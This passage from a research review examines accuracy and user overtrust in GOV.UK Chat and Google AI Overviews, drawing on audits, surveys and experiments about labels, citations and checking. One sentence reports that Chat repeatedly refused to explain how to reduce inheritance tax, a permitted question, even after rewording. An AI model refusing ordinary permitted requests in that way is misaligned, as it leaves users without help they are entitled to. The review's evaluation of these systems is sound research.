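The Government Digital Service (GDS) reports that accuracy rose from 76% in its earliest benchmark to 90% across all topics, partly because of better models and partly because of changes to the rest of the system. In the newer version, described in *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (GDS, 2026), the model first classifies the user's message, for example as a greeting, a request for advice or a question that guidance can answer. For a question, the system searches for passages of guidance with a similar meaning and favours current, authoritative ones. After the model writes its answer, a final check blocks anything that is inappropriate or breaks the rules, such as advice.

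The 2023 version worked with whole pages, some of which were too long for it to handle. The newer version splits each page into sections by heading. According to a record of the system published in October 2025 by DSIT, the government's technology department, the collection contains roughly 100,000 pages, split into 700,000 pieces.

Subject experts and automated tools assess the answers, and GDS counts an answer as accurate only if it meets all the standards of published GOV.UK content. Many of the 10% of answers that fell short addressed only part of the question. For the web pilot, GDS staff reviewed 1,084 pairs of questions and answers by hand. For the app pilot, they reviewed the answers to 1,338 questions within Chat's scope. GDS does not say which questions it used to calculate the 76% and 90% figures, so the rise may partly reflect a different mix of questions.

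GDS also reports that Chat answers 88% of the questions within its scope. If the 90% accuracy figure applies only to answered questions, about 79 of every 100 questions within scope get an accurate answer. Unanswered questions are a smaller problem for trust than inaccurate answers, since a user who gets no answer knows to look elsewhere.

The more accurate Chat is, the less users can overtrust it. A user who believes every answer has a calibration gap of 0.10 when Chat is right 90% of the time, compared with 0.24 when it is right 76% of the time. GDS could therefore have reduced overtrust by making Chat more accurate, without changing anyone's beliefs. But the comparison is valid only if users and GDS mean the same thing by an accurate answer. Someone who counts incomplete answers as correct could reasonably put Chat's accuracy above 90%.

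GDS also reports that 73% of app users found Chat useful and 64% were satisfied. It attributes these figures to a follow-up survey, and the only survey it lists among its methods for the app pilot has 45 responses. The percentages match 33 and 29 of 45 respondents, so the 73% almost certainly represents 33 people, out of the 641 who had access. Even if the 45 had been a random sample of app users, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 59% to 84%. That range includes the nearly 70% from 2023, so we can't conclude from the surveys that users found the newer version more useful, although it was probably much more accurate.

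### Shorter warnings in the app

The web version of Chat had three introductory messages about the technology and its possible errors. For the phone app, the Government Digital Service (GDS) condensed them into one to save space on the smaller screen, "without losing clarity", according to its *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026). New users also go through three screens before they start. One covers Chat's purpose, one reminds them that AI can make mistakes and encourages them to check the sources, and one explains how GDS uses their data.

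GDS also made Chat look more like the rest of GOV.UK. In 2024 it had used the avatar to help set Chat apart, but in the app it removed the avatar from the chatbot's messages and applied the new GOV.UK colours. It wanted a design that was "distinct but not different" and still fitted the brand. GDS had good practical reasons for these changes, and the app still labels Chat experimental. But the closer match could also bring back some of the trust that the earlier design was meant to discourage.

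After the first visit, the app still provides links to sources with each answer and encourages users to check them. A help page, *About GOV.UK Chat* (2025), explains hallucination and has a section headed "Double-check your answers". Repeating a short warning with every answer may be more effective than showing a long one once. However, GDS found in 2024 that brief text on a start page was not effective enough, and it has not published a comparison of the app's warnings with the timed messages.

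GDS has also not published a later figure to compare with the 80%. It says it measured "user trust" in the two later pilots, but its report on them gives no result. The 45 survey responses covered users' motivation, how useful they found Chat and how satisfied they were. When a reader asked in the comments what else GDS had learned about managing expectations and building trust, the lead product manager described the three new screens. The closest thing to a later finding is in the design post, where GDS reports that users found Chat more capable than they had expected from a government chatbot. Those users had apparently started with low expectations, which suggests that the GOV.UK name does not always raise them.

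GDS reports that users liked being able to check answers at the source, but its posts on the pilots give no figure for how often they checked. The public evidence on GOV.UK Chat includes a reasonable estimate of actual accuracy, but no measure of perceived accuracy or of how many people act on an answer without checking it.

The launch publicity also gave a different impression from the warnings. GDS released Chat quietly to app users on 26 March 2026 and announced it on 14 May. The government's press release, *Millions to get faster, easier access to government support*, uses the word "reliable" eight times, mostly about Chat's answers, and does not mention that they can be wrong. A user who had read it would see the app's warning after the government had already told them the answers were reliable.

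Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026) reports that more than 7,800 people had asked over 15,000 questions by the official launch, and that the level of performance was the same as in the last pilot. At that level, one answer in ten is inaccurate or incomplete, which would mean something like a thousand such answers in seven weeks. Whether they did any harm depends on what they were about and whether anyone checked them.

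### Outside tests after the launch

Tax was among the most popular subjects, and outside testers concentrated on it. In May 2026, the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), which publishes tax guidance for people on low incomes, asked Chat a series of common tax questions. Some answers were good. When LITRG asked whether £5,000 of bank interest meant filing a tax return, Chat correctly gave the savings income threshold as £10,000 and added that other factors could still require a return.

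LITRG's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) describes problems with other answers. When the testers asked whether capital gains tax would be due on a house given to a sister, the answer was no. But tax law generally treats such a gift as a sale at market value, so the giver may owe tax. The testers also asked whether someone with a £33,000 pension would have to repay their winter fuel payment. Chat's answer began with a confident "No". That is right if the pension is the person's only income, but other income could take the total over the £35,000 threshold. However, the answer went on to suggest checking this and linked to the correct guidance.

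LITRG worries that people will read only the first line of such an answer, which would mean missing the advice to check it. LITRG found lower accuracy than GDS's 90%, but it points out that its sample was much smaller and covered only tax. The lower accuracy may mean that Chat is worse on tax than on other subjects, or that the testers chose harder questions than most users ask.

The consumer organisation Which? tested Chat with questions its readers often ask. Chat repeatedly declined to explain how to reduce inheritance tax, even after the tester reworded the question. It explained the tax on rental income fairly well but left out that landlords must choose between a £1,000 allowance and deducting their actual expenses, and that mortgage interest is not a simple deductible expense. It also omitted new reporting rules for landlords earning more than £50,000, although it described those rules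 in detail when asked directly.

Omissions are more dangerous than refusals because they can mislead readers about the tax rules, and nothing in the text shows that something is missing. GDS's engineers write that when GOV.UK lacks a full answer, Chat should give a partial one and acknowledge the limitation. But the landlord answer read as complete, and only someone who already knew the rules or opened the guidance would have noticed the gaps.

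*The Times* also reported criticism around the time of the launch from the tax expert Dan Neidle, who said Chat gave "misleading" answers to tax questions and gave the impression of offering advice (National Technology News, *UK government launches Claude-powered AI chatbot*). *GOV.UK gets conversational as government launches AI chatbot* (Horton, 2026) lists childcare thresholds and capital gains tax among the reported problems. The government disputed Neidle's account and said Chat's responses to the questions had been appropriate.

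One exchange shows how both sides could be partly right. Public Sector Network's *The model is not the service*, a consultancy paper, describes a question about what would happen to someone's tax-free childcare if their income rose from £99,000 to £100,000. Chat reportedly answered that they would stay eligible because the scheme had no upper income limit affecting them at that level. Eligibility ends when expected adjusted net income, which can differ from salary, goes above £100,000. Someone at exactly £100,000 might therefore remain eligible, so the conclusion could be correct. But the answer didn't mention the limit, which the person would have just reached, and one more pound of income could make them ineligible.

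These examples can't be used to estimate an error rate, but they show what the remaining errors can look like on a subject where mistakes cost money. GDS described its inaccurate answers as more often incomplete than invented, and several of these examples fit that description. Incomplete answers are the hardest kind of error for a trusting reader to catch.

Users bear most of the cost of a mistake. Which? explains that people who act on a wrong answer still owe the tax and may have to pay a penalty. HMRC, the tax authority, may be bound by its own incorrect advice, but only if relying on that advice was reasonable and enforcing the law would be unfair enough to be an abuse of power. Which? thinks users are unlikely to get a penalty overturned by blaming Chat, because the app repeatedly tells them to check the official guidance.

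## Google's AI Overviews: how accurate they are and how often people check them

Google Search users get AI Overviews without asking for them, unlike GOV.UK Chat, which people have to open. Google decides which searches receive an Overview and usually places it above the ranked links. Users can remove Overviews only temporarily, by adding "-AI" to a search or switching to the "Web" tab, according to *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (Grossman, Liu and colleagues, 2026).

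More than 2 billion people see Overviews each month, and Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) suggest in *Measuring Google AI Overviews* that many of them may not realise AI wrote the text. Those who don't can judge an answer only by its wording and Google's record, so their weight on the host product, w in the simple formula for perceived accuracy, would be close to 1.

### How often an Overview appears

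Xu and colleagues ran 55,393 searches from Google's public list of trending queries over 40 days in March and April 2026. An Overview appeared for 7,583 of them, or 13.7%. The rate was 64.7% for queries that began with a question word, such as "how" or "is", and 9.5% for the rest.

In December 2025, Grossman and colleagues found Overviews on 51.5% of 5,000 real user queries. The two studies' rates differ mostly because they used different queries. The other study used trending queries, more than half of which were about sport and three-quarters of which were no more than three words long. Both studies found that short queries and those not phrased as questions produce fewer Overviews. When Grossman and colleagues also tested trending queries, only 8.1% produced one.

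Neither list shows how often a typical person sees an Overview. *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) is a better guide. It recorded what people in the United States searched for on their own computers in January and February 2026, and about 42% of those searches triggered an Overview.

Overviews are therefore most common when someone asks a question. People who ask a question usually don't know the answer, so they would have trouble noticing a mistake.

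### Whether the cited pages support the answer

Xu and colleagues used a language model, Grok 4.1 Fast, to split the Overviews into 98,020 factual claims, about 13 per Overview. The model then compared each claim with the full text of the pages the Overview cited and gave the claim one of five labels.

| Label | Share of claims | Example from the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Clear: a cited page states it directly | 84.6% | Ryan Coogler won his first Oscar for the screenplay of *Sinners* |
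| Vague: the pages support it only loosely | 4.4% | The 2026 Oscars would end around 10:30 p.m. |
| Ambiguous: the pages disagree with each other | 1.4% | The film *Good Grief* came out in 2024 |
| Incorrect: a cited page contradicts it | 2.7% | The Artemis II mission orbits the Moon (the page describes a flyby) |
| Omitted: no cited page mentions it | 7.0% | The ticket site AXS sells tickets for the Coachella festival |

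The last three labels add up to 11.0% of claims, or about 1.4 unsupported claims per Overview. The cited pages supported every claim in 42% of Overviews and fewer than half of the claims in just under 3%.

Two people rechecked 100 of the model's verdicts and agreed with 98; in the other two, the model had rated the Overview too favorably. Even so, 11.0% is probably too high. The researchers did not collect the text of social media pages, so any claim that rested on a Facebook post or a YouTube video counted as unsupported. If all the claims that might have come from such pages were supported, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Weather forecasts caused a similar problem because the researchers often saved the cited page hours or days after the Overview appeared, when the forecast had changed.

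The audit measures whether readers could confirm an answer by opening its links, not whether the answer is accurate. An unsupported claim can still be true. For example, AXS may well sell Coachella tickets, even though none of the cited pages mentions it. Nearly two-thirds of the unsupported claims are like this one, in that the cited pages don't mention them. A supported claim can also be false if the page it came from is wrong.

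Xu and colleagues also compared the sources cited in Overviews with Google's ordinary results. Nearly 30% of the cited websites did not appear on the first page of results for the same search. On a credibility scale from 0 to 1, the cited sources averaged 0.73 and the whole first page averaged 0.61. But the top-ranked link scored slightly higher than the Overview's sources for the same searches (0.78 against 0.74). The comparison matters for trust transfer because people's confidence in Google Search presumably comes mostly from the links at the top of the page. A good record for the top link is only partial evidence that an Overview is reliable, because the Overview draws on different pages and rewrites them.

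### How often the answers are right

The New York Times asked Oumi, an AI start-up, to test the accuracy of AI Overviews. Oumi ran 4,326 Google searches using questions from SimpleQA, a public set of short factual questions with known answers, and used AI tools to grade the Overviews. According to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, 85% of answers were correct in October 2025, when Google was using Gemini 2, and 91% in February 2026, with Gemini 3. Google replied that the study had "serious holes".

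TechSpot notes that the AI tools that graded the answers may have made errors. The test questions came from a benchmark rather than from Google's users, who may ask easier or harder ones. The rise from 85% to 91% is more informative than either figure alone, because a fixed set of questions makes the two models easier to compare.

Oumi also found that the linked pages did not fully support 37% of correct answers with the older model and 56% with the newer one, The Decoder reports. About half of all the newer model's answers were therefore correct but could not be fully confirmed from their own sources. Counting every unsupported answer as wrong would have made Overviews appear to get worse, even though their accuracy improved.

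News reports used the error rate to estimate the number of wrong answers. TechSpot's figure of more than 57 million inaccurate answers an hour is a tenth of Google's roughly 5 trillion searches a year, converted to an hourly rate, which assumes that every search shows an Overview. If 42% do and 9% of those are wrong, the figure is about 22 million an hour. Both estimates assume that users' questions are as hard as the benchmark's.

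### Health questions

In January 2026 The Guardian published an investigation into health advice in Overviews. *Alarm at false health advice on Google AI* (2026) reported that an Overview had told pancreatic cancer patients to avoid high-fat foods. According to Health Tech World's *Google’s AI health summaries risk patient harm, investigation reveals* (2026), doctors normally recommend the opposite, and specialists feared that following this advice would make patients more likely to die. Another Overview wrongly listed a pap test as a test for vaginal cancer. The Eve Appeal, a cancer charity, noticed that repeating the same search produced different summaries, drawn from different sources. Grossman and colleagues also found Overviews less consistent than ordinary results when they ran a search twice.

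Google said the vast majority of its Overviews were factual and many of the examples were "incomplete screenshots". Slashdot's *Google AI Overviews Put People at Risk of Harm* (2026) also reports that Google said Overviews were about as accurate as featured snippets, the short web page extracts it has long shown above its results. If so, people who trust Overviews as much as they trusted snippets would be misled no more often than before.

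The Guardian's examples can't show how common such errors are. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) tested Overviews more broadly. They entered 3,611 health questions into Google in September 2026 and got an Overview for 96.4% of them. The questions came from HealthBench, an OpenAI test in which physicians wrote a marking scheme for each question, giving points for what an answer should include and deducting them for specific mistakes. Agnoli and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to mark the answers because it agreed with physicians about as closely as physicians agreed with one another.

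The Overviews earned 54.2% of the available points for accuracy and 21.6% for completeness. Most of the lost accuracy points (89%) were for missing content rather than false statements. Of the 861 Overviews given a general check for factual errors, 93.4% passed. But physicians had named specific inaccurate or harmful claims to avoid for 2,065 of the answered questions, and 22.2% of the Overviews for those questions made at least one such claim. One advised monitoring blood levels every two weeks for a drug that could become toxic within days. Physicians could foresee a mistake on these questions, so the error rate for health searches in general may be lower.

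The Overviews did much better on emergencies. They sent people to care with appropriate urgency in 94.9% of the cases that called for it.

HealthBench questions are also unlike most searches. Half are longer than 31 words, and some are whole conversations. Physicians wrote the marking schemes for chatbot answers, which tend to be longer than Overviews, so some of the missing content reflects the short format. But a patient who reads only the Overview still doesn't learn what it left out. The incomplete tax answers from GOV.UK Chat created the same risk.

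Agnoli and colleagues estimate that the cited pages supported only 56.7% of the statements that cited them, with a plausible range of 45% to 69%. Xu and colleagues had found 94.8% support in their health category, but that figure comes from 74 Overviews. Those Overviews answered trending searches, which were probably much simpler. The two teams also used different software to judge support.

An answer's score for accuracy and completeness had almost no relationship to how well its sources supported it. Overviews without citations scored about as well as those with them. This may be because the model writes much of the answer from what it learned in training, and the links only partly reflect where the information came from. Experiments have found that citations raise trust, but readers of these answers could not have used the links as a sign of quality without opening them.

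Overviews were also more likely to have no citations when the question was high-risk (17.6%) than when it was low-risk (6.4%). The difference was smaller among short questions alone.

*Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) examined searches about baby care and pregnancy. AI Overviews appeared in 84% of these searches. They often gave inconsistent information and often lacked medical warnings.

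Google says that Overviews tell people when to seek expert advice or verify what they have read. In February 2026, Gregory's *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews* reported The Guardian's finding that the company plays these warnings down. A general notice that AI responses may include mistakes appears below the answer, so someone who reads only the first lines may miss it. The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group had the same worry about GOV.UK Chat. The notice is also the same under right and wrong answers, so it can't help readers decide which ones to check.

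Outsiders have little chance of finding out how many people such errors harm. In *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information*, Menczer (2026) argues that when AI guidance hurts someone, no record of the harm exists outside the platform, and users have no way to report it.

### What people click

The strongest evidence on behaviour is Agarwal and Sen's experiment. They recruited 1,065 people in the United States who used Google and Chrome on a desktop computer, and had them install a browser extension for two weeks. They randomly assigned each person to one of three versions of Google search. For 396 people, Google looked as usual. For 374, the extension removed every Overview and moved the other results up to fill the space. The remaining 295 went to AI Mode, Google's chatbot-style search, but so many of them dropped out or found ways around it that Agarwal and Sen treat those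 results as exploratory.

More than 95% of people in the two main groups noticed no change or weren't sure whether there had been one. The results below are for searches that triggered an Overview or would have triggered one.

| Outcome | Overview shown | Overview hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks to outside websites per search | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Searches with no such click | 72% | 54% |

Overviews reduced clicks by about 38%, a figure Agarwal and Sen later revised to 39.8%. The two groups behaved alike on searches that did not trigger an Overview, which is good evidence that the Overviews caused the difference. The effect came almost entirely from Overviews at the top of the page. Those lower down made no detectable difference, although Google may place them lower for different kinds of search.

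In a survey at the end, both groups gave nearly identical ratings for the quality of information on Google, the ease of finding it and their overall satisfaction, though Overviews may save time in ways the survey did not capture. Trust in AI-generated information was also about the same in both groups, so two weeks without Overviews did not noticeably change it.

Pew Research Center, an American polling and research organisation, found a similar pattern in ordinary browsing. Its report *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) covers 68,879 searches by 900 US adults in March 2025. People clicked an ordinary result on 8% of visits to pages with an Overview and 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked a source inside the Overview on 1% of visits. They also ended their browsing session more often after visiting a page with an Overview (26%) than after visiting one without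 (16%).

Pew did not control who saw an Overview, and searches that trigger one differ from those that don't. In a follow-up, *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) found that the differences in clicking remained after they accounted for the length and form of the query and for each person's habits, but they don't claim that Overviews caused those differences. They also note that a phone may not show an Overview's sources until the user taps "Show more", which could be one reason so few people open them.

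These figures don't prove that people have stopped checking. When there is no Overview, people mostly click a result to get the answer, not to verify one they already have, so clicks would fall even if every Overview were perfect and people trusted them exactly as much as they should. People can also compare an Overview with the extracts below it without clicking, and more than half of the searches without an Overview ended with no click to an outside site.

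Whether a missing click matters depends on the question. Accepting the first answer carries little risk for someone checking when the Oscars start, but it could seriously harm someone with pancreatic cancer who is deciding what to eat. Fewer clicks are evidence of too little checking only for searches where a careful person would have opened a source. Neither Pew nor Agarwal and Sen have separated those searches from the rest, though Agarwal and Sen plan to break down their results by query type.

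The low rate of clicks on cited sources is more worrying when an Overview contradicts the page it cites, as 2.7% of claims did in Xu and colleagues' audit. Readers can't see the conflict in the Overview itself, and if people open a cited source on only 1% of visits, very few will discover it by clicking through.

### What people say they trust

In May 2025, the digital marketing agency NP Digital surveyed 1,000 US adults through the polling platform Pollfish. Of those surveyed, 41.1% said they trusted Overviews about as much as ordinary search results, 31% said they trusted them more and 27.9% said they trusted them less (Tobitt, 2025, *Survey suggests readers still click on links after reading Google AI Overview*).

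The 41.1% who trust the two equally may be judging Overviews entirely by Google's record, as trust transfer would predict. But they may instead have used both and found them about equally good.

Transfer alone doesn't explain the 31%. In the simple formula, perceived accuracy can exceed trust in the host only if the person thinks AI is more accurate than Google's ordinary results. Some respondents may believe that, while others may be reacting to things the formula leaves out, such as the Overview's position at the top of the page or its direct answer to their question.

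In the same survey, 43.8% of respondents said they clicked through to a website often or every time after reading an Overview, and only 4.4% said they never did. In Pew's browsing data from two months earlier, people clicked on fewer than one visit in ten. The two groups were different people, but such a large gap suggests that many people overestimate how often they look further. Of the survey respondents, 25.3% had noticed what they considered major errors, a figure that doesn't account for errors they missed.

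Comparing these answers with Oumi's 91% can't show whether users trust Overviews too much or too little, or by how much. The respondents said only whether they trusted an Overview more or less than ordinary results, not how often they expected it to be right. Oumi's test came nine months later and used benchmark questions that the respondents may never have asked. Pew's data can't show this either, because nobody graded the Overviews its panel saw.

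Agarwal and Sen measured trust and clicks in the same people. Among participants who could see Overviews, those with high trust in AI-generated information made about 0.1 fewer clicks per search than the others. This fits the idea that people who trust AI more check it less, but the trust question covered AI information in general, and the researchers did not grade the Overviews. Future studies could address both limitations by using a similar extension to save each Overview for experts to grade and occasionally ask users how likely it was to be right.

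## Experiments with AI answers on search pages

Search logs record what people click, but each person sees a different answer to a different question. In an experiment, researchers can show everyone the same text and change only the label, the layout or the links around it. *Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) reports an experiment of this kind, conducted with 4,927 US adults in March and April 2024.

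### The same text with and without an AI label

Participants read answers to nine questions. Five were about policy debates, such as whether more gun control leads to more or less crime. The other four were ordinary searches, such as how often adults need vaccines. Li and Aral had copied the answers from Google's AI Overviews, then called the Search Generative Experience, in January 2024.

Participants were randomly assigned to six groups of about 800. One group saw the answers as plain text without references and was told that generative AI had written them. Another saw the same text laid out as a featured snippet and was told that AI had not written it. The remaining groups saw the AI answers with something added: references, coloured highlighting, ratings from other users or an explanation of how AI search works.

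After each answer, participants rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that it was accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy. The trust score is the average of the five ratings, with the one for bias reversed. Participants also rated how willing they would be to share the answer with a friend. The table gives the differences in points on these seven-point scales.

| Version of the page | Compared with | Trust | Willingness to share |
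|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary search result | Plain AI answer | +0.043 | +0.141 |
| AI answer with references | Plain AI answer | +0.091 | +0.121 |
| One bad reference | Valid references | −0.021 | −0.008 |
| AI answer with highlighting | Plain AI answer | −0.157 | −0.179 |
| Only doubtful statements highlighted | Doubtful and supported statements highlighted | −0.338 | −0.490 |
| AI answer with user ratings | Plain AI answer | +0.018 | +0.022 |
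| Low user ratings | High user ratings | −0.213 | −0.286 |
| AI answer with explanation | Plain AI answer | −0.011 | +0.011 |

People trusted the text 0.043 points more when they believed it was an ordinary search result, but this difference could easily be due to chance. Li and Aral checked it with randomisation inference, shuffling the group assignments 500 times, and 27% of the shuffles produced a difference at least as large as the real one. The main analysis had found the difference statistically significant, but it probably overstated the certainty because it did not account for each person giving nine ratings.

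The evidence for an effect on sharing was stronger. Participants were 0.141 points more willing to share the text when they thought AI had not written it, and a difference that large appeared in only 2.4% of shuffles. The AI label seems to have made people slightly less willing to share identical text, and perhaps slightly less trusting of it. But the layout changed along with the label, so some of the difference may come from the familiar look of a snippet.

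If people gave everything on a Google page the full trust they have in Google, the label would have made no difference. The result counts against that simple kind of brand effect. But a small label effect doesn't mean that little trust transfers. In the simple formula for perceived accuracy, people credit an ordinary result with the host's reliability, h, and an AI answer with w·h + (1 − w)·m. The difference between the two is

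(1 − w)(h − m)

This difference is small if people put most of their weight on the host, or if they think AI is about as accurate as ordinary search. With h at 0.98, for example, a difference of 0.014 could come from w = 0.95 and m = 0.70, or from w = 0.30 and m = 0.96. In the first case nearly all the trust comes from the host, and in the second most of it comes from a high opinion of AI. Readers may also have judged the answers mainly by their wording, which the formula leaves out.

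Li and Aral's data can't separate these explanations because every group saw a Google-style search page.

The average was small, but trust varied between groups. Participants with a college degree, a background in technology or frequent experience with generative AI trusted the AI answers more than other participants did, and Republicans trusted them more than Democrats did.

### References, highlighting and other people's ratings

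Adding references raised trust by 0.091 points, about twice as much as presenting the text as an ordinary result did. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), participants also rated chatbot answers more trustworthy when the answers included citations.

For seven of the nine answers, Li and Aral made a second version with one bad link. The link was broken in five answers and led to an irrelevant page in two. Each participant in the references group saw the bad version of three answers, chosen at random. Their trust in those answers was 0.021 points lower, a difference indistinguishable from zero.

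People could discover a bad link only by opening it, and few seem to have done so. The group shown references made about 0.33 more clicks per page than the group shown plain AI answers. Even if every extra click was on a reference link, people opened only about one link for every three answers, and most of the links worked. The experiment is therefore good evidence that references raise trust in people who don't check them, but much weaker evidence of how people react after finding a bad one.

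The two remaining answers already had errors when Google produced them. The answer about how governments fight inflation recommended raising government spending and cutting taxes, which are ways to fight deflation. References raised trust in this answer even though it cited an article called "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation". The answer about vaccines gave too narrow an age range for a booster, and references had no detectable effect on trust in it.

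Inflation was also the only topic on which the AI label lowered trust by a statistically significant amount. The label may have made some readers careful enough to doubt a wrong answer. But Li and Aral tested nine topics, so one such result could be due to chance.

The highlighting was the closest thing in the experiment to a reliability signal. Li and Aral told participants that green marked statements for which Google had found similar content, and orange marked those for which it had found different content or none. Li and Aral had chosen the orange statements themselves, after finding conflicting evidence online. Some pages had both colours and others had only orange.

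Li and Aral conclude that highlighting lowers trust whether it shows high or low confidence. The design supports this only weakly, because no participant saw a page with only green (high-confidence) highlighting. Trust was 0.338 points lower on pages with only orange (low-confidence) highlighting than on pages with both colours, while highlighting lowered trust by 0.157 points on average. If participants saw the two kinds of page about equally often, almost all of the fall came from the orange-only pages.

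Lower trust may also have been the right response, since the statements marked in orange were disputed. A good signal should make people doubt only those statements. Participants rated each answer as a whole, so their scores can't show whether this happened.

The ratings from other users were invented. Each page showed a percentage of users who had found AI information on the topic helpful, but a computer picked the number at random, between 65 and 95 for high ratings and between 5 and 35 for low ones. Trust was 0.213 points lower with low ratings. Although the ratings were unrelated to the quality of the answers, they changed trust more than twice as much as references did.

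The explanation of AI search described its strengths and limits, including the risk of misrepresented facts. On average, the explanation had no detectable effect on trust, much like the opening warning in the Behavioural Insights Team's chatbot experiment. But it raised trust among participants who had never used generative AI. One likely reason is that the text also said high-quality web results significantly reduce hallucination.

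Li and Aral also report that people who trusted the AI answers more made more clicks and spent less time on the page, but trust explained only about 0.1% of the variation in each. The click count also included clicks participants made to fill in the ratings, so it is a poor measure of how much they checked the answers.

### Summaries that tell one side

Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, tested whether an AI answer changes what people think, which trust ratings don't measure. In April 2025, 2,004 US adults each looked at a mock search page about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. The page listed twelve results in random order, of which four described benefits, four described harms and four were neutral.

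One group of about 400 people saw only the search results. The others also saw a 100-word AI summary, at the top or in the middle of the page, that covered either only the benefits or only the harms. GPT-4o wrote the summaries from the results on the page, so the first group had access to all the information in them.

On a six-point scale, summaries of benefits made attitudes 0.38 points more favourable, and summaries of harms made them 0.40 points less favourable. Both effects are modest, about a quarter of a standard deviation. Summaries of harms also shifted people's intentions and views on policy by about a third of a point. Summaries of benefits had smaller effects on both, which could be due to chance.

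Attitudes toward raw milk and the other topics shifted more when the summary was at the top. The extra shift was 0.26 points for harms and 0.15 for benefits, though only the figure for harms was statistically significant on its own. Placement had no detectable effect on intentions, policy views or how much participants said they trusted the summary. A survey that measured only trust would therefore have missed the effect on attitudes.

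The effects of the summaries also depended on people's general trust in AI. Summaries of benefits shifted attitudes more among people who trusted AI more, with each extra point on a six-point trust scale adding about 0.25 points to the shift. Below roughly the middle of the scale, these summaries had no detectable effect on attitudes. Trust in AI made no detectable difference to how much summaries of harms shifted attitudes, but people who trusted AI more changed their intentions and policy views more in response to them.

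Xu, Dash and colleagues asked about general trust in AI only after participants had seen the page. Finding the summary convincing may have led some participants to report more trust in AI, so the direction of cause and effect is uncertain.

The experiment also had no summary credited to a person, and any short text that repeats one side of a debate might shift opinions by the same amount. Everyone saw the same style of page, with invented web addresses and links that didn't work, so the results can't show whether a trusted search engine makes a summary more persuasive.

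The design is an unusual but useful test of accuracy. Every summary left out half of the argument, although the researchers did not grade the summaries as right or wrong. Participants could see the missing half in the results on the same page, but their views still moved toward the summary.

### Changing the page around the text

A few experiments have kept the text the same and changed the product it seems to come from. Huschens and colleagues found similar credibility ratings whether text appeared in a ChatGPT window, on a Wikipedia page or in plain type. They also varied who had written the text. Each participant read two introductions from Wikipedia and two written by ChatGPT, on topics such as Canada and the US Senate. The product shown therefore did not always match the text's real source. Some people, for example, read Wikipedia's words in a ChatGPT window.

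The median rating for trustworthiness was 4.25 out of 5 in all three formats. Participants read ChatGPT's writing faster and found it clearer and slightly more engaging, but not more trustworthy. Scores so close to the maximum leave little room for a familiar page to raise trust. Harder or more disputed topics might have given a different result.

Participants saw ChatGPT's text presented as an ordinary Wikipedia entry. This resembles an AI feature inside a trusted product, except that participants had no AI feature to judge separately from Wikipedia.

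Anderl and colleagues examined why the format of an answer mattered in their experiments but its brand did not. Participants in the ChatGPT group watched a video in which the answer appeared as if someone were typing it. In the second experiment, these participants rated their sense of dealing with an intelligent being at 3.53 out of 7, compared with 2.56 for people who read a static encyclopedia entry. People who felt this more strongly also tended to find the information more credible.

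The researchers could not randomly assign that feeling, so something else may have made the information seem credible. If the feeling was the cause, people should find it easier to spot errors in an AI summary on a search page, which is usually a block of text, than in a chat. Companies that turn search into a conversation would then make errors harder to notice, even if the answers and the brand stayed the same.

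A newer experiment by Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero partly supports this. They found that false health texts gained credibility both in a ChatGPT conversation and as posts in a discussion forum, where the apparent authors were people. The conversational style may explain more of the effect than the use of AI. Four-fifths of the participants were women, most were university students or other young adults, and the researchers excluded 49 people who could not correctly say which format they had seen. Real users who don't notice where a text comes from may respond differently.

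All three experiments compare rival products, so they don't show whether people transfer trust from a product to an AI feature inside it. Someone who trusts Wikipedia and ChatGPT equally would give the same ratings in both, whether or not they would trust an AI feature more because it was in Wikipedia.

### Search and chat on one page

People increasingly have a chatbot and ordinary search results available together, which should make checking easier. In *Blending Queries and Conversations*, 22 people answered four yes-or-no health questions, such as whether traction helps low back pain, before and after using a screen that showed Bing web results beside a GPT-3.5 chatbot. Each time, they also rated their confidence from 1 to 7. The researchers took the correct answers from Cochrane reviews, which combine the evidence from many medical trials.

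| Question | Correct before | Correct after | Confidence before | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do antioxidants help female subfertility? | 64% | 36% | 1.36 | 5.00 |
| Do sealants prevent tooth decay? | 77% | 100% | 3.82 | 5.96 |
| Does melatonin help with jet lag? | 55% | 95% | 2.82 | 5.41 |
| Does traction help low back pain? | 59% | 14% | 2.09 | 5.50 |

Across all four questions, participants gave 56 correct answers out of 88 before searching and 54 afterwards. Their average confidence rose from 2.5 to 5.5. On the question about traction, 19 of 22 people had the wrong answer after searching, and they were about as confident as on the questions that nearly everyone got right.

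The chatbot wasn't solely responsible. People who used only web search were right 77% of the time, compared with 76% for those who used only the chatbot. Those who used both were right 47% of the time, mainly because they tended to do so on the two hardest questions. Earlier research had found that ordinary web searches raise confidence even when they lead to wrong answers.

Participants' comments suggest some reasons they accepted the chatbot's answers. One was bothered by the missing sources but would still "trust 100%" what the chatbot said. Another accepted an answer because it sounded logical. Because the study had only 22 participants and used an old model, it is better evidence of how people reason than of how often they go wrong. The correct answers were known, but the researchers did not grade each chatbot reply, and the screen had no brand that participants could already trust.

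The design came from an earlier study by Capra and Arguello, whose participants trusted unfamiliar claims from an AI when these appeared next to facts they already knew. Capra and Arguello called this "trust transference". Because it happens within a single answer, it could occur in any product, including one the user has never seen before.

*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) had better control over accuracy. It gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions, each with an answer from a GPT-4.1 chatbot already on the page. The chatbot gave each participant three right answers and three wrong ones, in random order. One question asked which animals other than primates first recognised themselves in a mirror. Participants could question the chatbot further, press a button for web search or use any other source. A browser extension recorded which pages they opened.

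Most participants either checked on all six questions or never checked. Eighty-two opened a non-AI source, such as an ordinary website, for every question, 63 never opened one, and 54 opened one for only some questions.

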